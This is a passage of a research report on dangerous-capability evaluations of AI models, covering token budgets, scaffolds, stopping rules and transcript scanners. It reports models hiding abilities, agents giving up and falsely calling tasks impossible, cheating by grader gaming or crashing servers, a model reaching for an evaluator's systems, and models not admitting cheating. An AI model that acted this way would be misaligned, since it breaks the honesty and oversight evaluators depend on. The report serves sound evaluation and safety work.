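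Even fine-tuning may not work on every model. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe a test model whose ability mostly stayed hidden despite the prompting and limited retraining they tried, although they expect that stronger methods might succeed.

### What the developers say

Developers agree that outsiders are useful but want a smaller role for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Outsiders might confirm a developer's tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, for example in biological weapons. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for a developer's claims.

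The critics have in mind only the second of the Frontier Model Forum's three roles. To confirm a result, assessors may rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring. If the prompts were weak, the assessors will get the same low score, and a reader may be reassured by the agreement. The Forum notes that replication often exposes errors, or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. But assessors who can use their own methods are more likely to find an ability the developer missed. The Forum says these assessors may benefit from a version of the model with limited safety training, and that their work is most useful when a model is near or above a threshold.

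Security is the developers' most serious objection. Someone with a model that doesn't refuse requests could use it for an attack, and a leaked record of how an evaluator got past the safeguards would help others do the same. Deeper access also exposes trade secrets. For instance, an outsider can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. The Forum therefore wants assessors to receive only the information they need and to prove in advance that they can protect it.

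Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk. An evaluator can fine-tune a model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices. Companies in other industries already give auditors temporary accounts and confidential reading rooms. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers may lack the staff time for these precautions, and some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too inefficient for large models. Their case is persuasive for fine-tuning, which developers have allowed before, but much less certain for white-box access, which outsiders have yet to try on a closed model.

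The Forum says that exact replication may be impossible if a developer's technique depends on company secrets. That is commercially reasonable, but it means outsiders may be unable to check the technique that produced the score. They can still try to beat the score with their own methods.

The Forum also worries about wasted effort, because few organisations can do this work securely, few experts combine skill in elicitation with knowledge of weapons or hacking, and new assessments take a lot of time and money. It suggests giving testers a list of known weaknesses so that they do not search for them again. This makes sense when the aim is to find new flaws, but checking a low score requires some duplication. The Forum itself says that confidence grows when independent groups reach similar conclusions by different methods.

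Most critics would keep internal testing. They disagree with the Forum mainly about who should choose the assessors, the timing and the depth of access. Under the Forum's approach, the developer makes these choices. A company that expected an unwelcome score could follow all of the Forum's advice and still give a friendly assessor only brief, black-box access to the model.

### What outsiders still cannot show

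After one outside team fails to beat a score, adding more teams helps only if they try different things. Suppose each team has a 30 per cent chance of finding the technique that works. If five teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 83 per cent. If all five start with the same public scaffold and published tricks, the chance may be little better than 30 per cent.

Fine-tuning has its own limit: it needs good examples. In the contest between the two teams, a stronger model supplied them. There may be no stronger model to supply examples for the most capable one, and no human expert can supply them for a task that no person can do. AISI adds that perfect performance is hard to demonstrate on messy, open-ended work. Redwood Research also worries about more mundane failures, such as a model needing more examples than anyone has, or a future model design on which this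 kind of training doesn't work.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons, which might adapt to resist elicitation. But such a model might also be easier to catch, because it would have to work out when to hide an ability and could reveal this in its written reasoning. Success on password-locked models therefore shows that a method can work, but can't reliably tell us how often it would work on a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons.

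Charnock and colleagues also point out that a model can change so much during a long evaluation that the released version is no longer the one the outsiders tested.

Apollo Research has suggested reporting how much computation it takes to bring out a behaviour. An evaluator might report that a dangerous ability first appeared after a given amount of computation with the best known methods, or that it had not appeared by then. A second team could beat that result by finding the ability with less computation. The figure would still depend on the methods known at the time, and it would leave out human ingenuity, which Palisade's agents lacked when they could not connect to another machine.

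## How much effort is enough

An evaluator who reports a low score has decided that more work was not worthwhile. That decision covers three kinds of effort: the token budget for each attempt, the number of attempts, and further work on the agent, which can fix faults that extra running time would not overcome. Researchers have measured the effect of token budgets fairly thoroughly, but they know much less about how a score changes as evaluators keep working on an agent.

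### Larger token budgets

In their March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular reran some of their private cyber tasks with much higher limits than evaluators normally use. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They tested models released before and during November 2025. AISI also gave the agents a way to summarise their earlier work so that long attempts would fit in the model's context, and Irregular did something similar.

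Success rates rose for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI also found that success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If s(B) is the success rate with a budget of B tokens, B₀ is the starting budget and b is the gain from each doubling, then

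s(B) = s(B₀) + b × log₂(B/B₀).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens. At that rate, the model would need about 660 million tokens to reach 50 per cent. An evaluator could easily mistake this curve for a flat one, because going from 50 to 60 million tokens adds less than 1.5 points.

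AISI warned that it had tested only cyber tasks and had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. It also could not tell how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffold.

In July, AISI reported that larger token budgets lengthened models' time horizons. It used an 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models at the time, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

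Progress across models from the past year also appeared faster when AISI gave them more tokens. The trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore underestimate both what today's model can do and how quickly later models will reach a threshold.

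AISI had kept the smaller budget deliberately. It said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the 2.5-million-token cap understated what models could do but made them comparable over time. Without the cap, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their horizons. Its longest task then took a person 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, and the steeper trend may partly depend on it.

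### Where extra tokens stop helping

The paper behind AISI's July post, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers more than hacking. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit many answers within an attempt. In half the attempts, it was told whether each answer was right. The table compares results at the top of each benchmark's usual budget range with results at the largest budget tested. The last column gives the gain per doubling of the budget.

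| Benchmark | Change in token budget | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 |
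| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets beyond their usual levels would improve scores little on either software benchmark. The evidence is good for SWE-Bench Pro but weak for TerminalBench, where the budget rose by only about a third. TerminalBench's gain per doubling of the budget was close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks.

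Scores plateaued most clearly on HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens and a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, and HealthBench gives the model no tools for this. But Humanity's Last Exam has no tools either, and its scores rose by 12 points, so the lack of tools can't be the whole explanation.

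On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the models submit more answers added 25 points when they learned whether each one was right, but only 9 when they did not. Evaluators should therefore consider what feedback an attacker would get. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out at once whether an exploit worked, whereas someone asking how to grow a pathogen may wait weeks. In AISI's cyber tests, the models learned when they had succeeded, which is realistic for cyberattacks but would be more feedback than an attacker would get in many biological cases.

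Older models often stop benefiting from extra effort sooner. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models in the study, levelled off earlier than most of their successors. In "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. Claude Mythos Preview also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps.

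Even recent models do not always benefit from a larger token budget. When METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens in the Claude Code scaffold, the model's preliminary time horizon on software tasks barely changed. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared published results and found diminishing returns among models from every half-year period, although the budget at which scores peaked was generally larger in later periods. Diminishing returns are compatible with AISI's logarithmic curve. The peaks are stronger evidence against it, but Ruiloba Portilla mostly compared different models rather than running each one at several budgets.

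A flat curve may also reflect the test more than the model. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three or more times in a row. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, between 92 and 100 per cent of unsuccessful attempts ended this way, with tokens left. A higher token cap could hardly have changed those results; the evaluator would have had to get the agent to try something new.

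### More attempts

The newest version of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's other simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, an evaluator who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing only failures.

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, an evaluator needs

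n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

independent attempts, where p is the success rate on each. That comes to 9 attempts if p is 30 per cent, 59 if it is 5 per cent, and 299 if it is 1 per cent. The evaluator therefore has to decide how rare a success would still matter. Stein-Perlman's *model evals for dangerous capabilities* ties this to the threat model and recommends many attempts where an attacker could make them, as with computer code.

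McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that split the same budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The ten short attempts raised the average score from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench. They added only 3 to 6 points on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

Splitting a token budget across short attempts works only if each attempt has enough tokens to make useful progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts began to beat one long attempt at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, this took at least 23 million. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

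*Interaction Scaling* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a small test of Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, choosing the best of several independent attempts solved 80 per cent of the tasks, while a single agent that learned from feedback solved 58 per cent. With 5,000 tokens, the independent attempts solved 78 per cent and the single agent 93 per cent.

But long attempts can also become less productive. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares coding agents with human experts in programming contests that score how good a solution is rather than whether it is right. After an agent had summarised its earlier work a few times to free up space, it improved no faster than it would have by starting afresh, and often more slowly. The human experts kept improving faster than that. Evaluators therefore can't assume that one long attempt is the best use of a large budget,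 even with a recent model, and need to compare it with several shorter attempts.

### Work on the agent

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) gives the best-known estimate of how far work on an agent can improve its performance. It reviews techniques such as giving a model tools, showing it worked examples and choosing the best of many answers. For each technique, it estimates how much more training compute would have given the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C scores as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the technique is worth C′/C. For instance, a small model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on some tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the technique was worth more than 20 on those tests.

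The five- to twenty-fold gain that AISI's 2025 protocol cites appears to come from this paper, but Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques gave more than a five-fold gain and some more than a twenty-fold gain, and many of their figures were lower bounds. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900-fold on tests of following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any single estimate.

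The figure is now mainly of historical interest. Current models are already trained to follow instructions, reason step by step and use tools, so an evaluator can't get those gains again. The figure also describes what each technique added on particular benchmarks, not how long an evaluator should keep looking for new techniques.

More recently, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 general-assistant questions with each of three scaffolds: a simple loop, one that planned before acting, and one that divided planning, acting and reviewing between separate roles. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent with the simple loop and 84 per cent with separate roles. Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds on these questions than the two smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the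 scaffold.

The 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of the scaffold's structure. The simple loop had a different web tool and no text editor, so some of the difference may come from the tools. The figure also leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and the gap fell to 14 points when Starace counted those runs as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by only about 6 points on the same questions. More structure could also lower scores, as Claude Haiku 4.5 got just 23 per cent of the easier questions right with the version that planned first.

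The other comparisons also have weaknesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold shifted scores by up to 27 points, but that is a difference of 4 out of 15 customer-service tasks, each attempted once. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) draws on many more results, from a public leaderboard for software repair. When teams had entered the same model with at least two scaffolds, its scores typically differed by 15.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for repeat entries of the same model and scaffold. The teams entered at different times and may have put in very different amounts of work, so the larger gap does not isolate the effect of the scaffold either.

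Two scaffolds can also get the same score by solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 tasks, so the two scaffolds together solved 38. Some of those differences would also appear if the evaluator ran the same scaffold twice. Still, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also finds that scaffolds can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score, and recommends testing several.

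The developers' own products had no clear advantage over METR's scaffolds in METR's comparison. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop about half the time with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's other scaffold only 14.5 per cent of the time with GPT-5. The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that competent scaffolds often get similar average scores, while one that doesn't suit the model or the task can lower scores substantially.

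How the scaffold handles a model's memory can greatly affect its score. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger gain in points. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's memory features. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

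ARC Prize publishes both results and uses the lower one to compare developers. An attacker with access to the same memory features would get the higher result.

These studies compare finished scaffolds, so they don't show whether a fourth week of work is likely to improve results. METR hoped in 2024 that a small, experienced team could reach its recommended level of elicitation within a month, but it did not report how scores rose during that month. On the leaderboard, one team entered the same model three times with a scaffold of the same name and solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks. The team may have improved the scaffold between entries, but the scores do not show how much work it did.

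### Four stopping rules on one curve

The stopping rules proposed so far can give very different scores for the same agent. Suppose an evaluator fixes an agent's prompt and tools, then measures its success at different token budgets. Tokens cost $1 per million. Failed attempts use the whole budget, and each successful attempt uses the smallest budget in the table at which it succeeds. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

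| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4% | $1.00 | $25 |
| 2 million | 12% | $1.96 | $16 |
| 4 million | 20% | $3.72 | $19 |
| 8 million | 28% | $6.92 | $25 |
| 16 million | 36% | $12.68 | $35 |
| 32 million | 44% | $22.92 | $52 |
| 64 million | 48% | $40.84 | $85 |
| 128 million | 48% | $74.12 | $154 |

AISI suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed for judging whether an attack makes economic sense. Here the evaluator would stop at 2 million tokens and report 12 per cent.

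AISI reasons that cost per success rises again once longer runs mostly extend attempts that have already gone wrong. It can also rise while the agent is still making good progress. Going from 2 to 4 million tokens raises the success rate by eight points, but each extra success costs $22, which raises the average above $16. If the success rate rises logarithmically with the budget and every attempt uses its full budget, cost per success is lowest at about 2.7 times the budget at which the first successes appear, however far the success rate continues to rise.

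The measure reflects the danger from a criminal who has thousands of interchangeable targets and wants to break into as many as possible for the money. It is a poor guide to what the model can do, or to the danger from someone who wants to get into one particular hospital.

Suppose this evaluator followed METR's rule and started with 2 million tokens. After fixing four causes of failure, they found that the fifth was running out of tokens. When they raised the budget to 8 million, the agent began to fail in new ways. They would stop there and report 28 per cent.

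METR counts an incorrect token limit as a bug that evaluators must fix, but it does not specify the correct limit. Another evaluator who thought 8 million tokens was still too low would have to keep raising it. METR's rule is more useful for deciding when to stop repairing the agent than for choosing a token budget.

If the attacker in the threat model could spend $32 on each target, the evaluator would stop at 32 million tokens and report a success rate of 44 per cent. The attacker could also spend the money on four attempts of 8 million tokens each. Together, these would solve only 28 per cent of the tasks if the agent always solves the same ones, but 73 per cent if it has a 28 per cent chance on every task each time. The average curve does not show which case is closer to the truth, so the evaluator needs the results for each task. The evaluator would also need to raise the token limit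 whenever tokens became cheaper. At half the price, $32 would pay for a 64-million-token attempt, and the score would be 48 per cent.

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether extra compute stops helping agents solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues use a more exact test, which treats the curve of overall scores as flat if it is rising by less than 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. In this example, the evaluator would have to run the agent at 128 million tokens to learn that it had stopped improving at 64 million, and would report a score of 48 per cent.

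A test this exact needs a lot of data. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, 0.3 points is fewer than two successful attempts. With FrontierMath's 12 tasks and the same number of attempts at each, a single late success would add 1.7 points and make the model appear to be still improving. A curve can also be flat for one scaffold and not for another, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest.

If the developer had set a capability threshold at 40 per cent, the evaluators who used cost per success or METR's five causes would report the model as below it, and the other two would report it as above. For a dangerous capability test, the attacker's budget is the best starting point for choosing how many tokens and attempts to allow, because it connects the score to a particular threat. An evaluator can stop earlier if the curve has clearly flattened. METR's rule can then guide repairs to the agent,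 although the evidence gives no reason to prefer five causes to three or ten.

### The missing data

The best way to compare these rules would be to check them against what people later managed to do with the same models. For each of, say, ten models, evaluators would record the score after every round of work on the agent, at several token budgets and with enough attempts to measure each task's success rate. They would note the score when each rule's stopping condition was met. A year later, they would find the best score anyone had obtained from the same model with the attacker's resources. The best rule would be the one requiring the least effort among those whose reported score, plus a reasonable safety margin, rarely fell below this later score.

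This would extend the retrospective check that METR suggested in 2024. Developers would need to keep old models available and share records of what failed as well as what helped. Evaluators would also have to repeat the study as models changed, because AISI has found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set. AISI is also trying to predict scores at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. If those predictions proved reliable, an evaluator could estimate how much doubling the budget again would add to the score before running the test.

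## Whether spurious and genuine failures can be told apart

METR's rule for when to stop repairing an agent and the corrected score that follows both depend on evaluators correctly classifying each failure as spurious or genuine. A transcript can usually show that something went wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agent would have done if nothing had gone wrong.

An agent might refuse at message 40, continue when the scaffold tells it to, and run out of tokens 500 messages later without finding the flag. Anyone reading the transcript can see the refusal but can only guess whether the agent would have found the flag without it, and two careful readers could guess differently.

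### Faults in AISI's transcripts

UK AISI searched the 6,390 transcripts from its 2025 cyber tests for bugs and signs of under-elicitation. Staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. They then counted messages and tool calls, searched for phrases that signal a refusal, and had another model, GPT-4.1, check individual messages from a small set of runs for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided".

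The faults differed a lot between models.

| Model | What AISI found |
|---|---|
| B4 | A standard refusal sentence in 30 per cent of transcripts |
| B5 | The same sentence in 10 per cent of transcripts, and a usage-policy warning in 31 per cent |
| B1, B2 and B3 | On ten unsolved tasks, 20 to 60 per cent of messages called the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do |
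| A1 | Occasional refusals, and long messages announcing that it had tried everything |
| A4 | Frequent switching between approaches, but almost none of the statements the scanner looked for |

B4's refusals are easy to classify. The behaviour of A1, B1, B2 and B3 is harder, because these models often stopped working on a task without refusing it, which AISI calls a soft refusal. In one message, A1 wrote that it had failed because it had no access to the program it was supposed to analyse. The message would read the same under three different explanations. If the program was missing, the failure was an environment bug. If the program was there and A1 could not work out how to reach it, the failure may have been genuine. If A1 stopped trying with most of its budget left, METR would call the failure spurious.

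An explicit refusal does not always explain a failure. B5, the newest model from its developer, solved 55 per cent of the tasks at least once, although almost a third of its transcripts contained a policy warning. How much refusals seem to matter also depends on how evaluators count them. AISI's phrase search counted any transcript in which the refusal sentence appeared, even once. Its scanner measured the share of messages that contained a refusal or a similar statement, and that share was negligible for B5 on the ten unsolved tasks. Depending on the measure, an evaluator could argue that refusals had spoiled many of B5's runs or that they hardly mattered.

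AISI acknowledged that it could not tell from its data which faults would disappear with a jailbreak, a different prompt or a different scaffold. It had only spot-checked the scanner's answers, and it wanted a stricter protocol for manual review so that reviewers would record the same features in the same way.

### How accurate the scanners are

Evaluators can't closely read thousands of long transcripts, so they rely on scanners, which are automated checks for a particular pattern. A scanner can be a text search or a second model that reads the transcript and answers a question about it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes how to build a scanner and check that it works. Its contributors include researchers from AISI, METR and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

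Their procedure starts with deciding what the analysis is for, collecting the transcripts in a database and reading some of them. The researchers then turn a vague question, such as why the agent failed, into something they can observe, such as whether it refused. They build a scanner to detect this and compare its output with human labels before using the results.

Dubois and colleagues follow these steps with a scanner for refusals in cyber tasks. They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but the models also refused in ways that avoided the obvious words. So they gave a model the whole transcript and asked it to choose one of four labels:

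- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the agent objects but still makes real progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it never attempts the task

They measured the scanner's accuracy with an F1 score. This combines precision P, the share of flagged transcripts that really contain a refusal, with recall R, the share of real refusals that the scanner flags:

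F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On 400 samples, the refusal scanner scored 0.998, where 1 is perfect, for detecting whether the agent refused at all, and it chose the correct one of four labels 99 per cent of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced these results.

A single researcher supplied the human labels. Dubois and colleagues thought this was acceptable because refusals are fairly objective, and they recommend several independent graders for anything that requires more judgement. But identifying refusals also took some judgement. While checking the results, they noticed agents that abandoned a task and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the test machine was faulty, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that give up and call the challenge unsolvable.

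That is a sensible way to find runs worth a second look, but it does not distinguish an agent that has reached the limit of its ability from one that did not try or one that correctly noticed a broken task. Even a scanner that applied the wider definition perfectly could fail to separate spurious failures from genuine ones.

Scanners are also less reliable for rare faults than a high accuracy figure suggests. If crashes spoiled 50 of 1,000 failed runs, a scanner that catches 95 per cent of the crashes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other runs will produce about 48 correct flags and 48 false ones. If an evaluator removed every flagged run from the score, about half of the removals would be mistakes. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise checking a sample of unflagged transcripts as well as flagged ones, hiding the scanner's answers from the human graders, and repeating the whole check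 whenever the scanner's model changes.

They list several open questions, including how many labelled examples a check needs and how much reliability falls as transcripts get longer. The second is a problem for dangerous capability tests because evaluators have good reasons to use larger token budgets, which produce longer transcripts.

### Half the failures looked fixable

METR applied its own three classes to 152 failed runs by agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It judged 68 of the failures genuine, 78 spurious and 6 trade-offs. It also grouped the failures by theme. "Bad reasoning" was the most common theme, at about 28 per cent, and the five largest themes covered about 74 per cent. The rest fell under twelve other themes.

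METR's rule of addressing the top five causes is attractive partly because, on these figures, five fixes could in principle prevent three-quarters of the failures. In practice they would prevent fewer, because nobody has an easy fix for bad reasoning. The twelve smaller themes would have contained only about three failures each, too few to show whether a fix had worked.

How much weight can the figure of 78 bear? One way to find out would be to give the same 152 runs to a second evaluator who had not seen the first one's labels. Simple agreement would be a misleading measure, because two people who labelled the runs at random in METR's proportions would still agree on about 46 per cent of them. Agreement statistics correct for this. In a simple version, if A is the observed agreement and C the agreement expected by chance, the corrected figure is

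(A − C) / (1 − C).

Two evaluators who agreed on 80 per cent of the runs would get about 0.63, a little under two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Dubois and colleagues recommend such statistics for subjective labels. Neither their refusal example nor AISI's transcript study measured agreement between independent reviewers, so the accuracy figures from this work don't show whether two evaluators would produce the same corrected score.

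The consequences of a disagreement grow with the number of failures that look fixable. Let s be the share of runs that succeed and f the share of failures that an evaluator calls spurious. If every one of those might have been a success, the true figure could be as high as

s + f(1 − s).

An agent might pass 30 per cent of its runs. Counting the failures that look fixable as passes would raise that to 37 per cent if they are a tenth of all its failures, and to 65 per cent if they are half.

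METR faced this problem in 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. A little work on the scaffold had already improved the model's performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable, so METR declined to give a confident upper bound on the model's capabilities.

The labels did not need to be very accurate to support that decision. Even if a third of the failures METR labeled spurious were genuine, there would still have been too many spurious failures to treat the model's score as an upper bound on its capability. Classifying failures is a much more reliable way to tell that a test is unfinished than to estimate what a finished test would have found.

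### Faults in the test itself

Environment bugs should be the easiest spurious failures to agree on, because METR counts any failure caused by a bug as spurious, but they are hard to find. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, describes a cyber task that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. While trying to get round the problem, the model ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems, which triggered a security alert. If it had stopped after a few attempts, the transcript might have looked like an ordinary failure on a hard task.

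Some bugs leave clearer traces. Dubois and colleagues supply a scanner that looks for "command not found", the message a computer prints when asked to run a program that isn't installed. A text search will find that message almost every time. But the agent may have mistyped the command, or not thought to install the missing program when it could have, so the evaluator still has to decide whether the test or the agent was at fault.

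Evaluators can settle many of these cases by running a known solution on the same machine as the agent, with the same tools and network access. If the solution fails, the task is broken for everyone, and if it works, the task is at least solvable. This check would have exposed AISI's misconfigured task without anyone interpreting a transcript. It would miss faults that affect only the agent's route to the solution, such as a website that blocks automated visitors.

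Bugs can also change a score without causing any visible error. Dubois and colleagues describe one in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test. Researchers discovered this only later. If a model refused after seeing the path, a reader of the transcript could not tell whether it would have refused a real request.

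CAISI advises evaluators who search transcripts for cheating to look for simpler problems at the same time. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists faults in the tools, the tasks and the way the testing software connects to the model. METR's overhaul of its own tasks in January 2026 showed that such faults are common enough to matter.

### Would the agent have passed without the fault?

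Evaluators can repair a fault and rerun the task to test whether the fault affected the result, but the rerun can succeed for reasons unrelated to the repair. METR's guidelines allow this method, and METR measured how much GPT-4o's performance improved when staff corrected its mistakes by hand.

An agent with a 30 per cent chance of passing each task will pass about 30 of 100 runs. Suppose the evaluator labels 40 of the 70 failures spurious, rewrites the prompt and runs those 40 again. Even if the new prompt makes no difference, about 12 of them will pass, and the score will rise from 30 to about 42 per cent. The score rises because the evaluator reran only failures, so results could change only from fail to pass.

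The increase would be smaller if the agent always passed some tasks and always failed others, because a second attempt at those tasks would change nothing. Most agents fall somewhere in between.

Evaluators can correct for luck by rerunning the same 40 failures with the old prompt too. If 12 pass with the old prompt and 25 with the new one, the new prompt probably accounts for about 13 successes. A more precise method would be to restart the agent from just before the fault, several times with the fault corrected and several times without. AISI's topics for future research include this type of question about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at a given message.

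A successful rerun doesn't show whether a failure was spurious or a trade-off, because the repair may have made the agent worse at other tasks. To find out, the evaluator has to run the repaired agent on tasks it could already do. A decline is hard to detect with few tasks. If an agent's true success rate falls from 60 to 50 per cent on 42 tasks, with one attempt at each before and after the change, the difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so the evaluator could easily see no fall. METR classed only 6 of GPT-4o's 152 failures as trade-offs, but evaluators who never test their repairs on other tasks will tend to mistake trade-offs for spurious failures.

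### Successes that may not count

Evaluators also need to tell spurious successes from genuine ones. Hamin and Edelman (2025) describe how CAISI searched the records of its past agent tests for cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. In one kind of cheating, solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as a walkthrough published online. In the other, grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

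Successful cheating was uncommon. CAISI found it in 0.1 to 4.8 per cent of transcripts, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating, and treats these figures as lower bounds. The lowest figure came from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark that does not test dangerous capabilities. The highest came from an internal cyber test, where some models crashed the target server by overloading it instead of exploiting the intended flaw. CAISI reports that unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

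CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a more elaborate scanner than the refusal scanner. Three models read each transcript along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each model gives a confidence from 1 to 10 for any cheating it detects, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. Averaging can hide disagreements that deserve a closer look, because scores of 9, 5 and 1 have the same average as three scores of 5.

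People then confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, which removes false alarms but cannot recover cheating that the scanner missed. AISI tested its own cheating monitor on examples that staff had already found by hand, to estimate how many it would miss. That estimate covers only kinds of cheating that people have noticed before. AISI also reads transcripts manually before publishing a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores.

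All five models in AISI's July 2026 analysis tried to cheat in some of their cyber runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1 per cent. AISI found that asking the models afterwards was no substitute for checking, because they did not reliably admit what they had done. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

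Evaluators also disagree about what counts as cheating. CAISI lists guessing the flag as a form of attempted cheating, though no guess succeeded. AISI's 2025 study allowed unlimited submissions and treated improbable guesses as a difference in behaviour between models. A more serious problem is that whether a success is spurious depends on what the evaluator is testing. A criminal who wants to take a hospital's server offline would not care whether the agent exploited the intended flaw or overloaded the machine. Crashing the server by overloading it is a spurious success in a test of whether the model can exploit software flaws, but may be a genuine one in a test of whether it can disrupt a server.

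An automatic score can also overstate an agent's ability when the agent hasn't cheated. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38 per cent (±19 points) of a set of real software tasks. METR staff then reviewed some of its work by hand, and none of it was good enough to add to the project without changes. The automatic score could be more accurate for attack tools than for ordinary software like this, because an attacker who needs a program to work once may not care whether it is well documented.

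### The limits of agreement: GPT-5.6 Sol

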